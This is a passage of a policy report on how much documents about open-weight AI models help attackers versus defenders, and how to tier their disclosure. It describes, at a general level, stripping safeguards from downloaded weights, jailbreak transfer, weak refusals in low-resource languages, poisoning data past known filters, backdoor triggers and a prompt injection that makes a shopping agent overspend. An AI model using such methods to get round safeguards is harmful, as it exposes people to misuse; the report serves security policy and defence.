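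Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often closer to these cases than to software flaws, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Detecting fakes is only a partial solution, because attackers can run their own output through a published detector and use whatever it misses.

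How much a publication helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence service may already know what a technical report contains, and a teenager may not understand it. Publishing code lets less skilled people use the knowledge, and publishing weights helps those who could not afford to train a model. An official should therefore ask which attackers a document would help, and not only whether the most capable ones already know what is in it.

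Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account. They were also writing mainly about publishing research and new models. A government that asks for documents about a model already in circulation faces a narrower question, although fixes are still difficult to find and spread.

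### Two ways open models differ from software

Developers usually fix a flaw in a program by changing a few lines of code, but a language model has no such lines to change. They can train the model further to stop a particular behavior, or try to make it "unlearn" something, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness better. The only sure way to remove the weakness is to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do each time someone finds a flaw. Even a retrained model may produce something harmful, because it generates new text and nobody can check all of it in advance.

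Even a good fix might never reach the copies already downloaded. A software company can block old versions from running or keep reminding customers to update, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

Software flaws and model misuse also differ in who gets hurt. A software flaw usually endangers the people who run the program, so each user who installs the patch leaves the attacker with one fewer target. Someone who misuses a model to harm other people can keep using the old version, so the victims are no safer however many other users install the update.

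Zingg and colleagues argue that more transparency currently favors attackers who want to get around a model's safeguards, but this does not mean that every disclosure about an open model favors them. In one kind of attack, instructions hidden in a web page make another person's shopping agent, for example, buy a more expensive product. That person has every reason to install a better version of the agent. Training pipeline code is ordinary software, so outside reviewers can find malicious code in it and the developer can remove it. Developers of both open and closed models can also use what they learn from attacks on an open model to protect their next models. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from studying open-weight ones.

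Defenders can also prevent harm without changing the model. If a model is good at exploiting a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw, which makes an attacker's old copy of the model less useful. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Officials should therefore ask whether someone can stop the harm, even when nobody can repair the model.

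### What a document adds once the weights are public

Publishing a document about an open model may add little to what attackers can do, because anyone who has the weights can already run the model, inspect it, train it further and look for weaknesses.

The reply applies the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed for the release of weights. They ask analysts to take six steps:

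1. Say what the threat is, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist already.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models increased it.

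The same steps work for a document if the comparison is between an attacker who has only the weights and one who also has the document. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses harmful requests less often in one language than in others. An attacker could discover this by trying a few languages, but a hospital that uses the model might never think to try. The report could therefore help the hospital more than the attacker.

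The marginal risk argument for disclosure is much weaker for information that testing the weights does not reveal. This is mostly what officials need to ask developers for, and attackers cannot learn it from the weights either. A published document can also save time for someone who has the weights but lacks the skill to study them. Marginal risk is a good reason to publish many test results, but it does not settle whether to publish the details of a data filter.

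Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But they expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved. By mid-2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could turn known browser flaws into working attacks in some of CAISI's tests, so the 2024 analysis needs updating.

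There are few good estimates of how much risk open-weight models add. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not systematically compare these models with closed models and existing tools. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add over closed ones. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI nevertheless treated this comparison as more important for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because the company could do little to intervene after publishing the weights.

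The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If ten documents each made attacks 5% more frequent than before, attacks would end up 63% more frequent, although each document's effect would have looked small. Shevlane and Dafoe account for this by asking what would happen if everyone in the field made the same choice. That question suits a regulator well because a disclosure rule applies to many developers at once. For the same reason, "someone else will publish it anyway" is a poor argument for a regulator to rely on.

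### A worked example

Records of attacks on ordinary software show that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack. But *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until someone published them, then fell rapidly. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

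A policymaker would hope for those declines, but they occurred where patches were available. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much depends on patches.

Suppose that attackers exploit some weakness in an open model twice a month. Over 12 months, that makes 24 attacks. If the developer publishes the details, attackers try six times a month. Defenders need one month to respond, and after that they stop a share f of the attempts. The number of successful attacks over the year is then

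6 + 11 × 6 × (1 − f)

If defenders stop 90% of attempts, f is 0.9 and the total is 12.6, about half the total without disclosure. If they stop only 10%, the total is 65.4, nearly three times the total without disclosure. The two policies produce equal totals when f is about 0.73. The last column of the table shows how much disclosure could raise the rate of attempts before it did more harm than good.

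| Share of attempts stopped after month one | Successful attacks in a year with disclosure | Increase in attempts at which disclosure stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.6 | 5.7 times the old rate |
| 73% | About 24 | About 3 times |
| 50% | 39 | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 65.4 | 1.1 times |

The bottom row, where defenders can stop only a tenth of attempts, is the main concern for open models. In that case, disclosure helps defenders more than attackers only if it increases attempts by less than about 10%. A document containing almost nothing new to attackers could still meet that test.

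### What a policymaker has to estimate

The share of attacks that defenders could stop usually matters most, and it is also the easiest number to overestimate. An official can start by asking who would do what after reading the document. Someone can check an answer like "The browser maker will fix these flaws", but "The community will develop mitigations" is too vague to check.

Defenders also have to respond quickly. In the example, defenders who need four months to get ready and then stop 90% of attempts still leave 28.8 successful attacks, so disclosure does more harm than good. They have to be ready in about three months for disclosure to help overall. Delay may do even more harm if attacks are concentrated early. Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a study which found that the total number of software exploits grew roughly with the square root of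 the time since disclosure. At that pace, 29% of a year's attacks would come in the first month.

An official also needs to know how much the document would increase attacks. One way to estimate this for a dangerous task is to give two similar teams the same model weights, give only one team the document, and compare their results in a secure setting. The teams should resemble the attackers who would gain most, because a test with world experts could show no difference if they already knew what was in the document.

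The number of attacks without disclosure is harder to estimate than the example suggests, since attackers may discover the information anyway. If attacks would have risen steadily from two in the first month to six in the twelfth, there would have been 48 without disclosure, and defenders would need to stop only about 36% of attempts for disclosure to reduce the total. But defenders might discover the information too. If they would have found the weakness after six months and then stopped 90% of the original two attacks a month, there would have been 13.2 attacks without disclosure, and publishing would have prevented less than one.

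Finally, an official should weight each kind of attack by its estimated harm, because a simple count treats a fraudulent email and a biological weapon as equal. Publishing a document that prevented a hundred email scams but made one catastrophe slightly more likely could easily do more harm than good. The official should also estimate the range of plausible values for f. If disclosure has a net benefit only near the top of that range, the developer should not publish the document until someone has shown that the defense works.

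## What each kind of detail gives an attacker

Zingg and colleagues reviewed the research on weights, training data and pipelines, and found that published weights help attackers more than any other part of a model. They found that data and pipeline details can also help attackers, but they do not say by how much and call for research to measure it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 include some measurements, mostly for weights and data filtering. Officials have to rely more on reasoning to judge how much test results and reports of flaws help attackers.

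### Weights

The weights are most useful to someone who wants a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put dangerous questions to models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing their safeguards. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the questions about biological weapons, but complied with up to 95% without safeguards.

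The researchers also gave the models harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters (individual weights), answered about 85% correctly. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, so the developers' safety training had mostly kept the models from revealing this knowledge rather than removing it.

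Multiplying how often a model knows the answer by how often it complies gives a rough measure of how much useful help it gives with dangerous requests. A model that knows 85% of the answers and complies 5% of the time scores 0.04. If it complies 95% of the time, it scores 0.81. Larger models know more, so an attacker gains more by removing their safeguards.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the measure may overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. One way of removing safeguards also lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though another did not. Even so, this item has the best evidence of any on the list, because the effect is large and appears in both model families. Zingg and colleagues add that a model's original training limits how far further training can raise its abilities.

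An attacker does not need skill to benefit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. But if one professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

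Defenders gain a lot from the weights too. They can scan a model for weaknesses, study its inner workings and run it on their own machines. Zingg and colleagues found, however, that having the weights only slightly improves an attacker's chance of working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Publishing one company's weights could also make other companies' models less safe. Zingg and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attacks developed with access to one model's weights also worked on other models, including some unrelated ones.

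Those studies are too old to show how often attacks developed using an open model's weights work on the best closed models of late 2026. The techniques that Fasano and colleagues used against GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's models, which suggests that such attacks may not carry over. But they do not seem to have developed those techniques using GLM-5.3's weights, so this is not a direct test.

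The developer of a closed model can at least respond to an attack transferred from an open model by adding a filter or suspending accounts. The risk of transfer is therefore a reason for caution before releasing weights, but a weak reason to withhold most documents about a model that has already been released. The main exception is a document that contains a working attack.

### Training data

Training data can show an attacker where a model's safety training is thin. Several studies from 2023 and 2024, reviewed by Zingg and colleagues, found that models answer harmful requests more often in languages that were scarce in their training data. This is probably because a model can process a language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognize it as harmful. A 2025 study supports this explanation, finding that models refuse in much the same way internally across languages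 but are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in languages other than English.

An attacker with the data could count how much text and how many safety examples each language has, and try the weakest languages first. This saves little effort for someone who has the weights. It probably helps most against a copy that a company hosts online, where each failed attempt could lose the attacker their account.

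Defenders can use the same information to fix the problem. Studies in the review found that adding safety examples in more languages reduces the gap.

Published data is less useful for finding poisoned documents, because attackers may need only a few and the harmful text need not appear in them word for word. An October 2026 study in the review describes how someone could hide an ability in encrypted form until a trigger unlocks it. Outsiders can more easily check whether the training data includes questions from a public test, which would make a good score on that test less impressive.

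If a developer publishes its training data only as a list of web addresses, whoever controls those pages can change them later. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from the list may then train a new model on poisoned text, though the original model is unaffected.

Publishing training data also exposes any personal information in it to anyone who searches it. Keeping the data private only partly prevents this, since researchers have extracted training data from closed models by prompting them.

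### How well data filtering works

Filtering training data deserves more attention than the other safeguards because it can still work after the weights are released. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for others they first removed documents related to biological threats. They found these documents with a list of terms and, in some versions, used a small model to check the documents the list had flagged. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

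The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest version of a test of threat-related biology, in which they could not compare the possible answers, but they showed no clear loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

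This is impressive for a safeguard on an open model, but 10,000 steps is not very expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attempt needs about $50 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand more, but they expect good training material to be harder to get. The collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

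Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied what happens when the material is easy to get. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtering worked better in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

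Then the researchers trained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, which are mostly available in public databases. This restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing for even the largest model cost only $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, though. The largest model needed about three to six times as much computing as the next largest, so restoring much larger models might be expensive. The researchers tested predictions about proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

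Filtering can therefore selectively remove an ability with few resources, but attackers with the right data can restore it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

Newer methods may make it harder for an attacker to collect enough of that data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly, in *DETER*. A billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, the computing bill would rise from $50 to $1,000, which is still small. But an attacker might also have to find 20 times as much specialist text, which could be much harder.

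### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. This matters more as models increasingly search the web themselves, although a person who can find the passage can also read it without a model's help.

Filtering also does little against behavior that needs no special knowledge, such as being abusive. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics, and it is unclear how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, Moonshot's cuts left Kimi K3.1 Pro with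 most of its ability to exploit software flaws.

Given such cases, and OpenAI's disappointing results with gpt-oss, an official should not accept "we filtered the data" as proof of safety.

### What the filter's details would give away

"How did you filter the data?" can be a request for several things, and some are much riskier to publish than others.

The documents that the developer removed are the most sensitive because they could give an attacker much of the training material that is otherwise expensive to collect. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and the code for their filter, but withheld the removed documents. Maiwald and colleagues described their filtering rules but withheld the models, the data and the code for restoring the lost abilities.

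The exact filtering rules are the next most sensitive. Zingg and colleagues cite studies from 2022, 2023 and 2025 indicating that someone who knows how a filter works can get poisoned data past it, but they do not say how much this knowledge raises the chance of success. The attacker here is an outsider who posts material online and hopes a developer will collect it. Keeping the rules secret does not stop an employee who already knows them.

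These attacks threaten the developer's next model, because the data for the released one is already fixed. Keeping the filter's rules secret therefore matters most while the developer is still using the filter. The old rules would be less useful for poisoning once the developer had switched to a substantially different filter.

A filter's exact rules might help someone restore what it removed. If the unfiltered data is public, the rules could come close to identifying the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their code at little risk because they worked with fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. A company that filters real weapons knowledge has more reason to withhold its code.

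Withholding details also makes it hard for researchers to learn from filters that fail. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. If it tells nobody why, another developer may repeat the mistake.

Filters can also remove too much. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove many harmless documents to avoid missing dangerous ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can waste good data. Casper and colleagues also warn that what filters remove can be biased. Outsiders who know only that a filter exists are unlikely to notice either problem.

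Much of this is possible without the exact rules. A developer could say which subjects it filtered, what share of documents it removed, how often the filter made mistakes and how the model's abilities changed. These facts would let researchers compare filters in general terms but would be of little use to someone trying to write a document that gets past the filter.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Even from this short description, an official can infer that the developers probably had no special filter for weapons knowledge, and can ask them about it. An attacker learns little from it that testing the model would not reveal.

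### Safeguard design and the rest of the pipeline

A description of how refusals were trained into the weights gives an attacker little extra help. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals without knowing how the developer created them.

Filters around the model are different, because a company that hosts the model for customers may depend on them. Zingg and colleagues found some evidence in studies from 2025 that attackers succeed more often when they have access to such filters. This access helps people who attack hosted copies, and it helps them most if many companies use the same filter.

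Those companies also need to know what protection they are getting. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after training could stop a model from using dangerous passages supplied to it, which data filtering could not do. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but no model withstood an attack that both retrained it and supplied the missing information. A hosting company that knew this would have a good reason to add its own monitoring. Neither the company nor the public would need to know the safeguard's exact settings.

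Publishing the code that loads training data helps defenders more than attackers. A dishonest employee can poison a model by manipulating which data it learns from, or in what order, and outside reviewers have a chance of noticing if the code is public. Researchers have already found malicious code in files shared alongside models on sites such as Hugging Face.

### Capability test results

An attacker can use published scores to choose a model. This could save some money, but anyone who has the weights can run tests, and official testers publish scores anyway. Attackers who lack the skill to test models gain the most, though probably not much. There is little direct evidence of how attackers use published scores, so this assessment rests mainly on what they could find out for themselves.

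Defenders gain more from published scores than attackers do, provided the scores include tests with the model's safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that as models grew, their danger stayed roughly constant with safeguards intact but rose once the safeguards were removed. A developer that publishes only results with safeguards intact could therefore make a much more capable model look no riskier than a small one, though this would not mislead attackers, who would remove the safeguards.

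The details of a test can matter as much as the score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used test of threat-related biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. An official who sees a score of 46% should ask whether the testers removed the questions a model could guess.

Test questions and answers can be more dangerous than the scores. Dombrowski and colleagues believe that publishing realistic, high-risk questions with expert answers could pose a serious security risk. They published their own dangerous questions without answers. Developers can similarly publish scores, the subjects tested and the test conditions while keeping the most hazardous material private.

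### Red-team findings and known flaws

Red teams attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Their reports can range from a general finding, such as that the model's safeguards fail more often during long conversations, to the exact prompts that worked and the model's answers. A general finding gives an attacker a hint, while the prompts and answers might include dangerous information that is useful even without the model.

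A working prompt mainly helps people who cannot remove safeguards themselves and have not found a copy without them. It may also help someone attack a hosted copy, or another company's model if the same attack works there. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks that need no access to the weights already succeed often, so one more prompt may not help attackers much. These points are arguments, however, and the review gives no figures for how much red-team reports help attackers.

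Backdoors are a more serious case because the trigger can be very hard to find. Zingg and colleagues cite a 2022 result that, in theory, someone can build a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to the model's weights. If a researcher published the trigger for a backdoor in a popular model, companies could block it, but anyone else could use it against companies that had not yet done so. The trigger is therefore far more sensitive than the backdoor's existence, which users need to know about.

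Defenders may not always need to know a backdoor's trigger. A 2025 theoretical result shows that adding a layer around a model can remove some backdoors without first detecting them. If such methods become practical, developers could warn users and offer a defense without revealing the trigger.

Publishing other flaws helps defenders only if someone can act on the warning. For instance, a company running a shopping agent can limit what the agent buys or ask customers to confirm each purchase.

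### Ranking the items

The ranking assumes that the weights are already public and that attackers do not yet have the item being ranked. It is partly a judgment, because for most items the evidence does not show how many more attacks would succeed if attackers had it.

| Item | Who gains most | Added risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who can run the model or download a copy without safeguards | Already incurred | Strong that people can remove refusals; weaker on real-world harm |
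| Documents removed by a hazard filter; expert answers to dangerous test questions | Skilled people who lack the specialist material | High | Moderate: the right data can restore abilities cheaply, but the experiments used stand-ins for weapons knowledge |
| Exact filtering rules still in use | People trying to poison the next model or identify the removed material | Medium to high | Limited: studies found that attackers can evade known filters, but the size of the gain is unclear |
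| Working attacks and backdoor triggers that few users can block | Less skilled attackers, and people targeting hosted copies | Medium to high | Limited: mostly reasoning, plus older studies of attack transfer |
| Detailed design of filters around hosted copies | People attacking online services | Medium | Limited: some evidence from 2025 |
| Training data that the developer kept | People looking for weakly protected languages or personal information | Low to medium | Moderate on weak languages; limited on how much the data helps find them |
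| General red-team findings | People with little time or skill to test the model | Low | Mostly reasoning |
| Capability scores | People choosing which model to misuse | Low | Mostly reasoning |
| Subjects and amounts filtered, with results before and after | Few attackers | Very low | Mostly reasoning |

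## Deciding who receives which information, and when

Tiered disclosure means giving different recipients different amounts of detail about the same model. Developers can often publish a general description and give the full details only to people who need them and can protect them. This approach is the main answer to the concern that information meant for overseers will help attackers.

Suppose testers find that a model's safeguards often fail in long conversations. The public could learn that the weakness exists. Companies that build products on the model could also learn roughly how long a conversation runs before the safeguards tend to fail, and that starting a new one helps. An outside auditor could receive the prompts and rerun the test. If some of the model's answers concerned weapons, a government laboratory could examine them.

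### Recipients and times

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about algorithms in general, treats disclosure to the public as the "gold standard" and disclosure to narrower audiences as an alternative or addition.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. Governments have limited resources to look for it themselves. Officials should therefore publish each item unless there is a reason to withhold it.

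Narrower groups can act on information in ways the public cannot. Downstream developers, who host the model or build products on it, can add filters or limit what the model may do. Researchers and auditors vetted for identity and purpose can test the original developer's claims. A government can compare developers, warn people at risk and, where the law allows, delay a release.

Judges can already issue protective orders that let the other side's lawyers and experts see a trade secret but keep it from journalists and the public. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, what the lawyers and experts find can then help determine how much to disclose more widely. An auditor could similarly read a sensitive document about a model first and advise on which parts are safe to publish.

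Recipients also need to be able to use what they get. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing part of an AI system from giving people access to it, which also requires resources and a usable form. A university group may have no computers that can run a very large model. A hospital may have nobody who can interpret a long technical report, and would get more from a page of instructions.

The right time to share information depends on what the recipient can do with it. Information that bears on the release decision, and warnings to people who need time to prepare, must arrive before the developer releases the weights. Users need instructions and the model's known limits on the day of release. Details of a flaw can often wait until someone has fixed it, but they should be disclosed by a set deadline even if nobody has.

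### Rules for sorting the information

Bommasani and colleagues propose different rules for different kinds of information. Developers can publish general details about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown. They should disclose specific vulnerabilities more carefully, giving advance notice to those who can fix them. They can publish commercial information that competitors already know, and give more sensitive commercial information to the government if the government can keep it secure.

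Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry's practices are so immature that companies could reveal more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. This is plausible for open models, since many developers have published almost nothing about their safeguards.

The rule on vulnerabilities needs an addition for open models, because sometimes nobody can fix the flaw. In those cases, developers should give advance notice to anyone who can limit the harm, such as a hosting company that can add a filter. They should also publish a general warning by a fixed date, because waiting for a fix could delay the warning indefinitely.

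Commercially sensitive information is not always dangerous. A list of data suppliers might interest competitors but be useless to attackers, so a government can reasonably hold a copy. The documents that a hazard filter removed may have no commercial value, but every extra copy increases the risk that attackers will get them.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a rule of "open design and closed exploit details". Under this rule, the public would see a system's design, its testing methods, who is responsible for it and its main hazards. Only trusted recipients would get the prompts that testers used to break it, the exact settings of its filters and instructions for getting around them.

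They illustrate this with an imaginary health chatbot that users trick into giving dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company updates its filter and instructions, then publishes a short notice that names the type of trick and the parts it changed, but keeps the full incident report internal.

Fixing a flaw before publishing a notice about it works well for a chatbot that the company hosts, but the trick that exploits the flaw would keep working on any downloaded copies of the model. The notice might still be worth publishing, since a general description of the trick would give attackers little and would help other companies see what to block. But the developer should warn those companies first.

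### Reporting tests for chemical and biological dangers

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon are hard to report, because the questions themselves may be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard that separates the method from the hazardous content. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform at its best, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded.

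Most of this information does not help attackers. For example, a developer can say before testing which scores would be reassuring. In a hypothetical case, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model cannot solve laboratory problems as an expert would, and a higher score would call for more tests. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

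Under the standard, developers should also provide a sample question and answer, but they may black out the dangerous parts. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the name of the pathogen, the genetic changes and about 600 words of procedure. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

A developer that leaves other sensitive details out of the public report can still meet the standard by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then makes a statement about them in the report. This first version of the standard covers only sets of test questions and tasks, not red-team exercises or trials with human volunteers. Its authors expect much of it to suit cybersecurity tests too.

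The Canadian government gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that testers who cannot publish a dangerous set of questions explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples. It says they can send successful jailbreaks securely to the developer or to government institutes. It also recommends withholding part of many harmless tests, because developers may train later models on published questions.

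### Releasing the model in stages

Developers can also give different people access to the model itself at different times. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between include staged release and online access. A developer that plans to publish weights can use the intermediate levels to learn about the model while it can still withdraw access.

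In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps:

1. Selected defenders use the model online to find weaknesses in their own systems and fix them.
2. Vetted defenders also train the model further on the developer's computers, to build tools that detect or block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers study the model's inner workings.
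4. The public uses the model online while the developer watches for misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

The developer can stop at any step. Each step also produces information that someone else needs. For example, misuse during the fourth step suggests what people will try with downloaded copies, so hosting companies should hear about it before the weights are released.

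Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next step and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Officials could ask developers to answer both questions in writing before the first step, when developers have less reason to adjust their answers to fit a launch date. Thinking Machines also runs a service for training models on its own computers, so it has a commercial interest in the second step.

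Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 with a two-week delay, during which it restricted the model's most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. If the projects' maintainers first heard of the flaws around that time, many would have struggled to fix them within two weeks.

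Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* presents the release as an example of structured access. But Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote that framework together, so neither Wagner's comment nor the framework is an independent judgment of how well the release went.

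*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two companies can keep that rule for as long as they like, but Z.ai's restrictions stopped working once anyone could download the weights. The two-week delay therefore helped only as much as defenders managed to do in that time.

A longer delay would give defenders more time. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so if a developer spends six months on these steps, a competitor may well publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Thinking Machines accepts that the steps have to be quick. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve restricted or staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. Developers could release the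 weights of less risky models openly without these stages, and would suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line.

### If the files leak

A government that collects sensitive files from every developer becomes an attractive target for spies and thieves. It might also be tempted to use reports of flaws for its own hacking. Bommasani and colleagues would have developers send it commercial secrets only if its information security is good. Dangerous material needs at least as much protection.

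The number of copies matters a great deal. Suppose that each office holding a document has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If five offices keep it for three years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 26%

If one office keeps a copy for one year, the chance is 2%. Officials should therefore ask who needs a copy, and for how long, before they ask how to protect it.

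Government officials often don't need copies of a developer's most dangerous documents, because an auditor can read them on the developer's premises and take away only conclusions. For files that officials do need, the rules should name the people who may open them and require officials to log each access, keep the files on computers with no internet connection and delete them by a set date. The government should also have to tell the developer promptly about any leak, so that the developer can change a filter or warn its customers.

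Some companies may not trust a regulator with their secrets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes an expert workshop whose participants suggested a neutral body outside government and industry. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. A neutral body might get franker reports, but it would need the same security rules because files could leak from it too.

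### If secrecy hides weak testing

A developer could call its tests too dangerous to describe when they are actually poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, but there were seven criteria that none of them met. None gave a sample question, fully explained how testers got the model to perform its best, or stated what specific results would have proved the developer's conclusions wrong.

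Small details of method can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. In the version OpenAI used, the models picked one right answer. When the test's creators later asked the models to pick every right answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had stated which version it used, outsiders could work out why the results differed without seeing any dangerous questions.

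Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met if the developer withheld details for security reasons and a third party vouched for them. That is reasonable only if the third party examines those details closely. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests are bad, as long as it gives readers enough information to recognize that. When the developer redacts that information, only the third party can tell whether the tests are bad. The third party should therefore state what it saw, how long it had, whether the tests were good enough and what the developer refused to show it.

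*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an investigation that shows why those limits matter. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, outside investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. A reader who knew only that an outside investigation had taken place would probably have trusted it too much.

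Several rules would make this kind of secrecy harder to abuse. Developers could be required to record a reason for every redaction, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes, and a law could limit which reasons are acceptable. Reviewers could publish their own findings beside the company's, as SecureBio does where publication is appropriate, so that the company cannot quote them out of context. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests letting a developer block publication of a review's findings, but still telling the public the review's purpose and dates. A developer that blocked several reviews in a row would then at least attract attention.

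### If vetting favors insiders

Developers may prefer to vet people and institutions they already know, such as former colleagues, large security companies and famous universities. Critics of the developer and researchers in poorer countries may never get access. A security company that gets early access to a strong model can also sell protection that its rivals cannot yet offer.

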